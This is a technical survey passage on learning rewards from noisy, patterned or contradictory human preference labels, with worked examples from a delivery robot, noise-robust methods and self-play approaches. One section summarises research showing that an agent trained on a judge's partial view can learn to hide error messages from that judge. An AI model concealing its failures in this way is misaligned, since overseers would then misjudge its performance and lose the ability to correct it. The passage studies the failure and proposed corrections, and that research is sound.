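TREND was also tested with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older vision-language model. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of the labels were wrong. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method that used the same labels and one demonstration without filtering the labels. On two other tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong and TREND also performed poorly, as one would expect when labels are close to random.

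The learned correction that Cao and colleagues add to a rough reward also limits the effect of wrong labels, because it can only range from −1 to 1 per step. Wrong labels therefore cannot move the total reward arbitrarily far from the rough one. This helps only if the rough reward is reasonable.

### Learning what the preferred clips have in common

SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, with tied clips in both, and discards the record of which clip was compared with which. It then trains a network to summarise sets of clips so that two random halves of the preferred set get similar summaries, while the preferred and rejected sets get different ones. The reward at each step is the similarity between the agent's behaviour so far and the summary of all the preferred clips.

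A reversed label puts two clips in the wrong sets, but neither clip has much influence on a summary of hundreds. Rajaram and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 40% of human labels in stored datasets. These are the scores for a simulated hopping robot trained on data from a partly trained agent, where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with adaptive denoising | SARA |
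|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| 10% | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| 20% | 50 | 63 | 83 |
| 40% | 59 | 54 | 66 |

The Preference Transformer fits rewards to pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. Its score rose when 10% of the labels were reversed, which shows how much results vary between runs. Over six datasets and four error rates, SARA scored on average 5.5 points higher than the Preference Transformer and 4.9 points higher than the version with adaptive denoising. But SARA scored lower than the Preference Transformer in 8 of the 24 comparisons, including one with 40% of the labels reversed. On another hopping dataset with no labels reversed, a method that learns directly from preferences scored 108 and SARA scored 80.

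The true error rates were probably higher than those in the table, because the human labels already contained mistakes. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 20% of all the labels would leave 32% wrong.

SARA also loses some useful information. If people compare route B only with route C, route B will usually end up in the preferred set, even if route A is much better. Behaviour that is better than anything in the preferred set may also earn less reward because it looks different. So far SARA works only with a fixed set of labels, which makes it hard to correct such problems by asking people about the agent's new behaviour.

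### How often human labels contradict the reward

Error rates for people vary enormously between studies. Rajaram and colleagues cite a realistic range of 5% to 38%, and a disagreement rate of 25% between people, both from work on language models. Other figures come from comparing human labels on simulated robots with a scripted reward:

| Task | Human labels that contradict the reward |
|---|---|
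| Backflips, labelled by five students | Nearly 40% |
| Turning a pen, recordings of people | 60% |
| Turning a pen, recordings that include a trained policy | 55% |

Cheng and colleagues recruited the five students, who had no background in robotics, and told them only that the goal was a backflip. Each student labelled 100 pairs for each algorithm, which took about five minutes, without knowing which algorithm had produced each clip. RIME learned to do repeated backflips from these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

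This result is hard to explain if the students' errors were random. At an error rate of 40%, 100 labels give the program about as much information as four correct labels for close pairs. In the simulated tests, RIME performed poorly on a running task with 40% random errors, even with 10,000 labels. The tasks are different, but the students' labels must have contained far more information than labels with 40% random errors would.

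A person can contradict the reward without making a labelling mistake. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model sometimes prefers the worse of two routes. If each pair of routes is compared equally often, about 15% of this person's labels contradict the true returns, even though the person behaves exactly as the reward model assumes. Most of these contradictions come from pairs with similar returns.

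The pen-task figures in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* need another explanation, because someone who answers at random contradicts the reward only half the time. With a few hundred labels or fewer, a contradiction rate of 55% could be chance, but 60% suggests that people were judging something else, such as how natural the hand movement looked. The paper treats these contradictions as noise that limits its method's performance.

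Yet policies trained on these labels did not fail. The paper's method scored 70 on the first pen dataset and 89 on the second under the same scripted reward that most of the labels contradicted. If the labels had simply been wrong 60% of the time, the learned reward should have been higher for the worse behaviour.

These scores do not show that the labels were good. Methods that learn from stored data tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, and on some standard datasets they do well even with a wrong reward. The method also used some direct imitation on the pen tasks. Most of the methods Rajaram and colleagues tested on the two datasets scored similarly, which suggests that the labels made little difference.

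Human labels can also be more useful than labels from the scripted reward. On one of the hopping datasets, Luu and colleagues used human labels because even large numbers of labels from the scripted reward did not work with any of the methods they compared. With ten human labels, their method scored 91, compared with 88 for an agent trained directly on the true reward.

Counting every label that contradicts the scripted reward as an error assumes that people should have judged by that reward. They may instead be considering where a movement is heading, or a quality that the reward leaves out. If their labels differ from the reward in a consistent way, filters such as RIME's may not remove them, because a reward model can learn the pattern and give those labels a low loss.

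### Estimating the error rate from repeated labels

A program can estimate the rate of random errors without a scripted reward by asking some questions twice. Two labels for the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability a that they agree is:

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the error rate gives:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Agreement between repeated labels | Error rate |
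|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 52% | 40% |

Labelling 100 pairs a second time takes one person about five to eight minutes and gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If 80 of the 100 repeated labels agree with the originals, the error rate is probably between 6% and 17%. That is accurate enough to decide whether a filter is worthwhile, but a program that uses a corrected loss should start with an error rate near the lower end of the range.

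The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If all the errors fall on the hardest half of the pairs, 80% agreement means an average error rate of 14% instead of 11%. People may also remember their first answer, so it helps to wait before asking again, mix the repeats with new questions and swap the left and right clips.

Estimating the error rate from repeated labels also counts uncertainty as error. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model and never slips will give the same answer twice about 79% of the time when comparing routes A and B, which gives an estimated error rate of 12%. Using that estimate in a corrected loss would count the uncertainty twice, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. To measure slips alone, the program can include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a robot that walks and one that has fallen over,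 and count how often people get them wrong.

Asking the same person again does not reveal consistent mistakes, so a second person should answer some of the repeats. Different people may want different things, but if they agree with each other and not with the scripted reward, random errors cannot explain the mismatch. For example, if two people agreed on 85% of the pen clips, the formula would give an error rate of about 8%, so their labels should match a correct reward about 92% of the time, not 40%.

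## Errors that follow a pattern

When two people make the same mistake about the same clips, something in the clips probably misled them. Asking a third person will not help much, because the same thing will probably mislead that person too.

Suppose route A includes a wait at a pedestrian crossing, and many viewers think the delivery robot has got stuck there. When they compare A with B, they reverse 75% of their answers. They make no such mistake in the other comparisons, because route C is bad enough that a wait makes no difference. If each pair comes up equally often, the overall error rate is 25%. Random errors at the same rate have a very different effect:

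| Comparison | Preference without errors | Random errors, 25% on every pair | Patterned errors, 75% on A with B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 88% | 69% | 31% |
| B with C | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| A with C | 95% | 73% | 95% |
| Fitted returns for A, B and C | 3, 1, 0 | 1.1, 0.4, 0 | 1.55, 1.8, 0 |

Random errors shrink the returns, but route A still ranks first, and more labels make that ranking more certain. With the patterned errors, route B ranks first, and more labels only reinforce this wrong ranking. The robot then loses 2 on every delivery.

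The comparisons with route C give some protection because A beats C more often than B does. People would have to reverse about 65% of their answers about A and B before B came out ahead. An overall error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs the errors affect.

### Where the errors fall

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call such errors feature-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends on features of the clips. They took labels from a scripted teacher on three simulated locomotion tasks and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them, using a different rule each time to choose which. They then trained agents with RIME, the method from the previous section that discards or reverses labels with a high loss. These are the average returns over five runs at an error rate of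 30%:

| Type of error | Pairs whose labels tend to be wrong | Walking, two legs | Running | Walking, four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Distance | Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Embedding | Clips that a neural network summarises similarly | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Magnitude | Clips that differ greatly in the force applied at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | Clips with similar returns under the current reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |
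| Distance and margin | A mixture of the two | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Embedding and margin | A mixture of the two | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Magnitude and margin | A mixture of the two | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | Clips for which the wrong label best fits the current reward model | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Every patterned error did more harm than random error on the running and four-legged walking tasks, but six of the eight did less harm than random error on two-legged walking. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 35 to 230, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. At an error rate of 10%, the patterned errors gave lower returns than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type, but some of those gaps were tiny.

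Errors on similar clips can be fairly harmless because similar clips should usually get similar rewards. This reasoning doesn't apply to margin errors, which depend on the returns the reward model predicts rather than the true returns. Early in training, the model may predict similar returns for a robot that is walking and one that is about to fall. No person could follow this error rule without seeing the model's predictions, so the margin results are better read as a stress test than as a forecast of how people will behave.

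Li and colleagues designed the adversarial errors to get past RIME's filter. This worked on running, where the return at an error rate of 40% was 26, compared with 309 for random errors. But on two-legged walking, the adversarial errors did less harm than random ones at every error rate. This may be because a wrong label that fits the reward model well is often about a close pair.

RIME did not reliably beat three methods with no filter: PEBBLE and two methods built on it, SURF and RUNE. SURF uses the reward model to label extra pairs, and RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree. At least one of the three did better than RIME in 94% of the settings on running, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking. But if all four methods were equally good, RIME would still fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the result on running is strong evidence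 against the filter. SURF was often the worst of the four, probably because it copies the teacher's mistakes onto new pairs.

Vision-language models also make errors that follow a pattern. Li and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compare images from two tasks, and most of the mistakes were on images that looked almost the same. On a pole-balancing task, 46% of the smallest model's labels were wrong, yet the agent trained on them reached a return of −201, where 0 is close to perfect. With random errors at the same rate, the return was −2,237.

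A program can still learn from labels with a 46% error rate if the errors are concentrated in pairs that look alike. If a teacher guesses on the 92% of pairs that look alike and gets the remaining 8% right, its error rate is 46%. But the labels on that 8% are completely reliable, and the guesses correctly indicate that the other pairs are close. If the same number of errors fell at random across all pairs, the program would need about 140 times as many labels as it would without errors.

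Patterned errors sometimes did more harm than random ones. On the pole task, the two larger models had error rates of only 7% and 0.8%, but agents trained on their feedback did worse than agents trained with random errors at the same rates. Each of these results comes from a single run. On a task in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time and no agent learned the task. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball, which would have misled a person too.

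### Several sources with a limited total error

One natural response to unreliable labels is to ask several people about each pair. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves how much this can help.

In each of K episodes, the agent runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources label the resulting pair of trajectories. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory with a probability that depends on the true returns. Each source's probability can differ from the ideal one in any pattern, as long as that source's differences add up to at most ω over the K episodes.

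As in Chen and colleagues' 2022 analysis, regret measures lost preference probability, not lost return, although the opponent here is always the reference policy.

When the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of these two terms. Their sum is at most twice the larger term, so the upper and lower bounds match.

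With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the statistical term √(K/M) is 50. If each source is off by 5 percentage points on average, ω is 500 and the total is 550. Using 100 sources instead of four would reduce the statistical term to 10, but the total would still be 510. Running for longer does not help either, because if the average deviation stays at 5 points, ω grows in proportion to K and the agent keeps losing about 0.05 per episode.

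The proof that ω is unavoidable uses sources whose labels don't reveal the better choice. Suppose the ideal judge would prefer one of two routes to the reference 55% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source picks its label by coin toss. The sources differ from the ideal judge only when the agent takes the better route, and then by 5 percentage points, so they stay within a budget of 500. The agent learns nothing from the labels and can do no better than take the worse route half the time, which gives an expected regret of about 250.

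Ignoring the deviations can be far worse. Shi and colleagues analysed a program that gives all the labels equal weight and allows only for random error. In the worst case, its regret is of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K:

| Average deviation per source | ω | Regret with weighting | Worst case for naive pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
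| 5 percentage points | 500 | 550 | 10,000 |

At 5 points, ω√K is 50,000, so naive pooling can lose on the order of all 10,000 episodes. The program's confidence region is too narrow and may exclude the ideal judge's preferences. An optimistic algorithm then keeps choosing policies that look good only because of the bias. Averaging over more sources narrows the region further but doesn't move it to the right place.

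Shi and colleagues' algorithm, RL-MSIP, allows for ω when it sets the size of the confidence region. It also gives each past comparison a weight:

weight = 1/√max(1, u)

The program calculates u by finding the plausible reward function that differs most from its current estimate on this pair, relative to how much the two differed on earlier pairs. A familiar pair has a u below 1 and keeps its full weight, while an unfamiliar pair with a u of 25 gets a weight of 0.2. Without this reduction, a label on an unfamiliar pair could move the estimate a long way, because there is little earlier data to constrain it. The weights limit the harm from each deviation, so together the deviations add a term of order ω to the regret instead of ω√K.

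The weight does not depend on whether the label agrees with the reward model, so unlike RIME's filter, this method does not throw away the labels that could correct a mistaken model.

The program needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and if the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Shi and colleagues suggest a default of √(K/M), which is 50 in the example and covers an average deviation of only half a percentage point. If the agent also has to learn how the environment responds, the regret bound includes an extra term that adding sources does not reduce, because all of them label the same trajectories. With 10-step episodes and 10 environment features, that term alone exceeds the maximum possible regret for the first 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants. The results are purely theoretical, so it is not known how the weights perform with neural networks or real people.

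### Errors in a hidden subset of cases

People may judge most situations well but be unreliable in a few. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper on one-step choices, estimates how much feedback a program needs when these unreliable cases are a hidden share α of all situations. In those cases, labels favour one action with probability ½ + ε, and feedback from other situations doesn't show which action is better.

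The number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/(αε²), because only a fraction α of them concern the problem cases and each of those answers is only slightly informative. Suppose 1% of deliveries cross wet cobbles, and people's labels for those deliveries split 60 to 40. To get within 1% of the largest possible loss, the program needs at least 4,000 queries. If the split is 55 to 45, it needs about 16,000.

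With labels as Gaikwad defines them, a flag on the problem cases would not be enough to solve them, contrary to another of the paper's claims. The paper argues that the program could collect labels for those cases only and follow the majority. But if people favour carrying on over slowing down in 60% of the wet-cobble clips, carrying on may be better and people right 60% of the time, or, equally possibly, slowing down may be better and people wrong 60% of the time. Both situations produce exactly the same labels, so the program cannot determine which one it is in, however many labels it collects.

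The lower bound still holds, but the problem is harder than the bound implies. The program needs evidence other than the labels, such as a record of which parcels arrived undamaged. A flag is still useful for deciding where to collect that evidence.

### Experts who are consistently wrong

If a program knows who gave each label, it can look for people whose answers differ from everyone else's. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe a method called TriTrust-PBRL that learns one trust value for each expert along with a shared reward model. The probability that an expert prefers the first segment is:

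P = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust × (R₁ − R₂)))

If route A's return is 2 higher than route B's, an expert with a trust value of 1 prefers A 88% of the time. An expert with a value of 0 guesses. An expert with a value of −1 prefers A only 12% of the time, so a label for B from this expert is evidence for A. Someone who has misread the instructions or mixed up the two keys can therefore be as informative as a good labeller.

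Training raises an expert's trust value when that expert's labels agree with the current reward model and lowers it when they disagree. Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the program could treat the good experts as adversaries and train the agent to do the opposite of the task.

Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with a reward model that predicts 0 for everything and equal trust in every expert. The first update then follows the majority. In synthetic tests with three reliable experts and one adversary, the program found the correct direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36% when the reward model started with large random predictions. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it chose the wrong direction every time. Experts who guess hardly affect the outcome, so it depends on whether reliable experts outnumber adversarial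 ones.

The method also improved policies. Using feedback from three reliable scripted experts and one adversary, it trained a robot arm to sweep an object into a hole in about 85% of tests. RIME reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE stayed close to zero. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, while RIME, the next best method, reached at most 570. Part of TriTrust-PBRL's advantage comes from knowing which expert gave each answer, which RIME does not use. The gap between methods was smaller when the fourth expert guessed instead of giving reversed answers.

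An adversary was sometimes more useful than someone who guessed. In a two-legged walking task with 500 labels, an agent trained on feedback from two reliable experts, two guessers and an adversary earned a return of 533. Replacing the adversary with a third guesser reduced the return to 263.

A single trust value per expert cannot describe someone who is right about most clips but wrong about a particular kind. In the pedestrian-crossing example, most viewers make the same mistake, so the program would treat their answers as right and lower the trust value of anyone who interpreted the wait correctly. It could also invert the answers of someone who wants something different from what the majority wants.

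### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

Some apparent errors come from a wrong assumption about what people are comparing. The Bradley–Terry model, as reward learning normally uses it, assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall the segment's regret, which is different from an agent's regret over training. If an action always has the same outcome, it is:

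segment regret = value of the first state − (rewards in the segment + value of the last state)

The values assume that the agent behaves optimally from that state on.

Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from the door and each step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first clip ends three steps from the door and the second ends seven steps away:

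| Clip | Summed reward | Value of the last state | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the door | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the door | −2 | −7 | 4 |

With the logistic function applied to the difference in segment regret, 98% of people would prefer the first clip.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a delivery game, including the dollar value of each outcome. The workers then compared short clips of a van driving around a grid. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The difference is small, but people who knew exactly what each step was worth still took into account where the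 van was heading.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up from 2023, examines what happens when a program treats such answers as judgements of summed reward. In the example, the program would learn that a step towards the door is worth 2 more than a step away. Rewards of 0 and −2 fit the answers, and with them the robot goes straight to the door. If all the clips have the same length, rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 fit equally well, but then the robot gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it never goes in.

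Knox and colleagues propose keeping the same loss but predicting preferences from segment regret. Calculating regret directly takes a lot of computation, because the value of every state changes each time the program adjusts the reward. They therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and calculate in advance how much of each feature a range of policies would collect from every state. For any new set of weights, the program can then quickly calculate each policy's total reward from a state and use roughly the highest total as that state's value.

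With about 18 to 90 of the workers' preference labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The summed-reward result depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve that model. Without that batch, it did worse than a random policy.

The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. When outcomes depend on chance, it also assumes they would mark someone down for buying a winning lottery ticket, because buying it was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they judge. Designers can also choose comparisons on which the two models agree, which they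 do if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and no chance is involved.

### When the judge cannot see everything

A judge can also apply the right standard but see only part of what happened, as with the badly placed camera in the first section. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can affect how much the judge sees.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The judge sees only a log of messages. Installing the driver alone is worth 1 and installing both is worth 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hides the error message. When the log mentions only the driver, the judge cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If both seem equally likely, the judge values the log at −2,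 the average of 1 and −5.

If the second installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

| Behaviour | True average return | Average return as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install both and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Install only the driver | 1 | −2 |

Even with unlimited comparisons, standard reward learning converges to the right-hand column, so the agent learns to hide errors. In this example, the agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only if the judge is at least 83% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure.

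But a suspicious judge can cause a different problem. If the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, because trying to install both and reporting errors is worth −2.5. A judge who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values that log at −4.4. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the judge rates a visible failure higher than a quiet log.

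Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if none of the best-looking policies is truly among the best, and the judge always sees the same thing in the same state, the learned policy must show at least one of the two. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because the judge overestimates it more. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true return and the judge underestimates it less.

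Lang and colleagues' correction builds the judge's beliefs into the reward model. For each run, the program averages the return over everything the judge thinks might have happened, instead of assuming that the judge's label compares the true returns of two runs. They tested this with simulated judges in four cases where standard reward learning chose the wrong behaviour, and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three.

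It failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the judge's answers reveal only the average value of the two possibilities. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with error messages switched off is consistent with every answer and leads the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

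The correction also requires an accurate model of the judge's beliefs. If there is no such ambiguity, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the estimated returns. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest it may be more practical to model what people expect about the few features that affect the reward.

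They also mention combining many cheap labels from people with a partial view with a smaller number from judges who see everything. For the delivery robot, a few people could watch each full route while the rest watch only the depot camera. If the two groups disagree about routes A and B, the camera view is the likely cause, and the labels from people who saw the full route are more trustworthy.

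## Preferences that contradict one another

Two people can watch the same full route, make no mistakes and still disagree because they want different things. Their labels then can't be measured against those of a single ideal judge. Their combined answers can also contradict one another, even if each person is consistent.

Suppose three residents rank the delivery robot's routes:

| Resident's priority | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
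|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| A smooth ride | B | C | A |
| Quiet streets | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to rate A above B, B above C and C above A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and preferences that contain one are intransitive.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can match every majority preference only if there is no such cycle. If three people rank three routes at random, a cycle appears 5.6% of the time. But an agent can produce thousands of trajectories, and Liu and colleagues show that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows.

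A cycle among bad options does little harm if one option beats all the others. With three people, the chance that such an option exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of options. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10% for 100 options and 1% for 10,000. This still holds if some options are more popular than others, but not overwhelmingly so. Nearly everyone prefers a robot that walks to one that falls over, so these figures probably understate the chance for most physical tasks.

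### What a reward model learns from a cycle

If people compare each pair of routes equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three routes the same return, because each route wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one-third with the other, which averages to half. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although in each pair two-thirds of people prefer the same route.

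Real samples are almost never perfectly balanced. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 69 times, B beats C 66 times and C beats A 64 times. That gives A 105 wins, C 98 and B 97, and the fitted return for A is about 0.1 higher than for the others. This difference is well within sampling error, but an agent that maximises return will take route A every time, even though two-thirds of people prefer C to A. Another sample could just as easily have put B or C first. More labels make the gap smaller, but some route will almost always be slightly ahead.

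The agent can also keep cycling through the routes if the program keeps collecting labels on the agent's latest behaviour. When the robot mostly takes route A, most comparisons involve A. C usually beats A and A usually beats B, so the model ranks C first. Once the robot switches to C, most comparisons involve C and the model ranks B first. After the robot switches to B, the model ranks A first again. This happens because a reward model scores each option relative to the options people compared it with, so the scores depend on the policy that produced the data (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*).

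An agent that keeps switching between the same few behaviours, while people's answers stay the same, may be caught in a cycle of contradictory preferences. To check, the designer can ask many people to compare each pair of these behaviours. With 100 labels per pair, a two-thirds majority is easy to distinguish from an even split.

### The minimax winner

An agent can instead choose at random, with probabilities set so that people prefer no alternative to its choice more than half the time on average. This solution is called the minimax winner. For the three residents, the agent takes each route a third of the time. Any single route then beats one route two-thirds of the time, loses to another just as often and ties with itself, so on average it does no better than the agent's random choice.

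When the majorities differ in size, so do the probabilities. Suppose that of ten people, four rank the routes A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B:

| Pair | Votes | Lead | Route left out | Its probability under the minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 to 3 | 4 | C | 40% |
| B over C | 7 to 3 | 4 | A | 40% |
| C over A | 6 to 4 | 2 | B | 20% |

The minimax winner takes each route with a probability proportional to the lead in the comparison between the other two. It takes C twice as often as B because C is the only route that beats A. A reward model ranks A first, B second and C third, so an agent that maximises its reward always takes A.

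If one option beats every other, the minimax winner always chooses it. But when outcomes depend on chance, that option may not have the highest average return. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 on 30% of days and −2 on the rest, while the main road is always worth 0. The shortcut is worth 1.6 on average, but people who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the main road's result in about 62% of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) avoids this mismatch by converting preference probabilities into margins, which equal differences in reward when a reward function exists. The agent then maximises its average margin.

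### Learning by self-play

The minimax winner is the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to produce the trajectory that people prefer. Training two neural networks against each other is often unstable, but Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one network is enough. The game has the same rules for both players, and whatever one gains the other loses. If both start with the same policy and update it in the same way, they remain identical, so the program needs to store only one.

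Their algorithm, SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy to produce a trajectory.
2. A judge compares this trajectory with each one in a queue of recent trajectories, usually 10 to 100.
3. The program sets the trajectory's reward to the share of these comparisons that it wins, and divides the reward equally among its steps.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

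For example, suppose the robot currently takes route A 60% of the time and routes B and C 20% each. Counting ties as half a win, C beats 57% of recent runs, A beats 50% and B beats 43%. Training therefore makes C more likely, and the rewards change as the robot's behaviour changes.

The convergence theorem applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. To follow this average, an agent picks one of them at random before each run and follows it throughout. If the update rule is no-regret, as DAgger also required, the average policy approaches a minimax winner. For episodes of H steps with A actions, the error after T updates is at most 8H√(log A / T). With 10 steps and 4 actions, about 220,000 updates guarantee that people would prefer any other policy to the average policy in at most 55% of comparisons. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks roughly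 in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

This bound assumes a tabular policy and exact knowledge of how often people would prefer each trajectory. The practical version of SPO uses a neural network and returns the single policy that does best in validation, so the bound does not apply to it.

### Where self-play helped

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they retrained throughout training. Programs provided all the preferences:

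| Type of preference | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | Choosing between three options | SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner, while the reward-model agent typically settled on one option |
| Consistent with a reward | Simulated robot control | SPO matched or outperformed the reward model |
| Consistent, with labels reversed at random | Simulated robot control | SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others |
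| Dependent on earlier behaviour | Earning as much as possible, but no more than a set amount in the last quarter | SPO consistently learned to earn more early on, while the reward-model agent often did not |

Random errors affected the reward model less than SPO because the reward model averages over many labels, while SPO uses each answer directly. The reward model was at a disadvantage on the history-dependent task because it scored each step without information about earlier steps. A reward model with memory might have done better.

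SPO also needs far more comparisons than people can make. It used a million in the tests with consistent preferences, compared with 2.5 million for the reward model, although the researchers did not try to reduce either number. At three seconds each, a million comparisons would take about 35 days without a break. In practice, SPO needs an automatic judge, such as a preference model that predicts which of two trajectories people would prefer. Such a model can represent cycles, but its predictions can be wrong.

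### Average policies and final policies

Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO with cyclic preferences on a simulated four-legged robot. The judge preferred final positions slightly further round a circle, and favoured greater distance from the centre up to a limit of 10. The robot's final position kept moving round a circle with a radius of about 10 as training continued. The policy never settled, although its final positions over all of training covered every direction, as the minimax winner's should.

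*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that with many standard algorithms, the average policy converges but the latest one does not. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy may therefore get a delivery robot that nearly always takes one route. Keeping every past policy would solve this, but it takes a lot of memory if the policies are large.

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy does converge. They developed it for language models that give a single reply, but the same idea works for agents. The objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy, such as the policy before training. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Each update raises the probability of options that beat a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. If the preference probabilities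 are exact, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates.

This equilibrium includes the penalty, so it can be far from the minimax winner. Suppose that before training the robot took route A 90% of the time and the other two routes 5% each. With the three residents' preferences, Nash-MD would converge to these probabilities:

| Penalty τ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Updates that guarantee a divergence of 0.01 |
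|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 2% | 20% | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 34% | 27% | 39% | 8 million |

A smaller penalty brings the policy closer to taking each route a third of the time, but the guarantee then holds only after 100 times as many updates.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the latest policy of another algorithm, which uses no penalty, converges to the original equilibrium. After an initial period, each update shrinks the error by a constant factor. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every option a nonzero probability. The three routes meet this condition, but adding a fourth that everyone dislikes would break it.

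Convergence is slower when the agent observes only the results of the options it tries. The error bound in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

Munos and colleagues found that blended opponents also worked well in practice when tested on text summarisation. A language model judge preferred summaries from the best Nash-MD version to those from pure self-play in 59% of comparisons, and to those from training against the fixed reference policy in 84%.

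### Agents that act over many turns

A single action can be hard to judge before its consequences are clear. For example, a chatbot that answers a question at once may seem better than one that asks for more details, until the answer turns out to be wrong. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) therefore compares whole conversations. Its algorithm, MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), extends self-play to agents that take many turns.

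MTPO estimates the value of each action as the probability that the finished conversation will beat one produced by the current policy, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The conversation used for comparison starts at the first turn, not at the agent's current state. For a delivery robot halfway down a side street, MTPO would compare its whole run with another whole run that might never have entered that street. MTPO then makes the actions with higher values more likely in each state.

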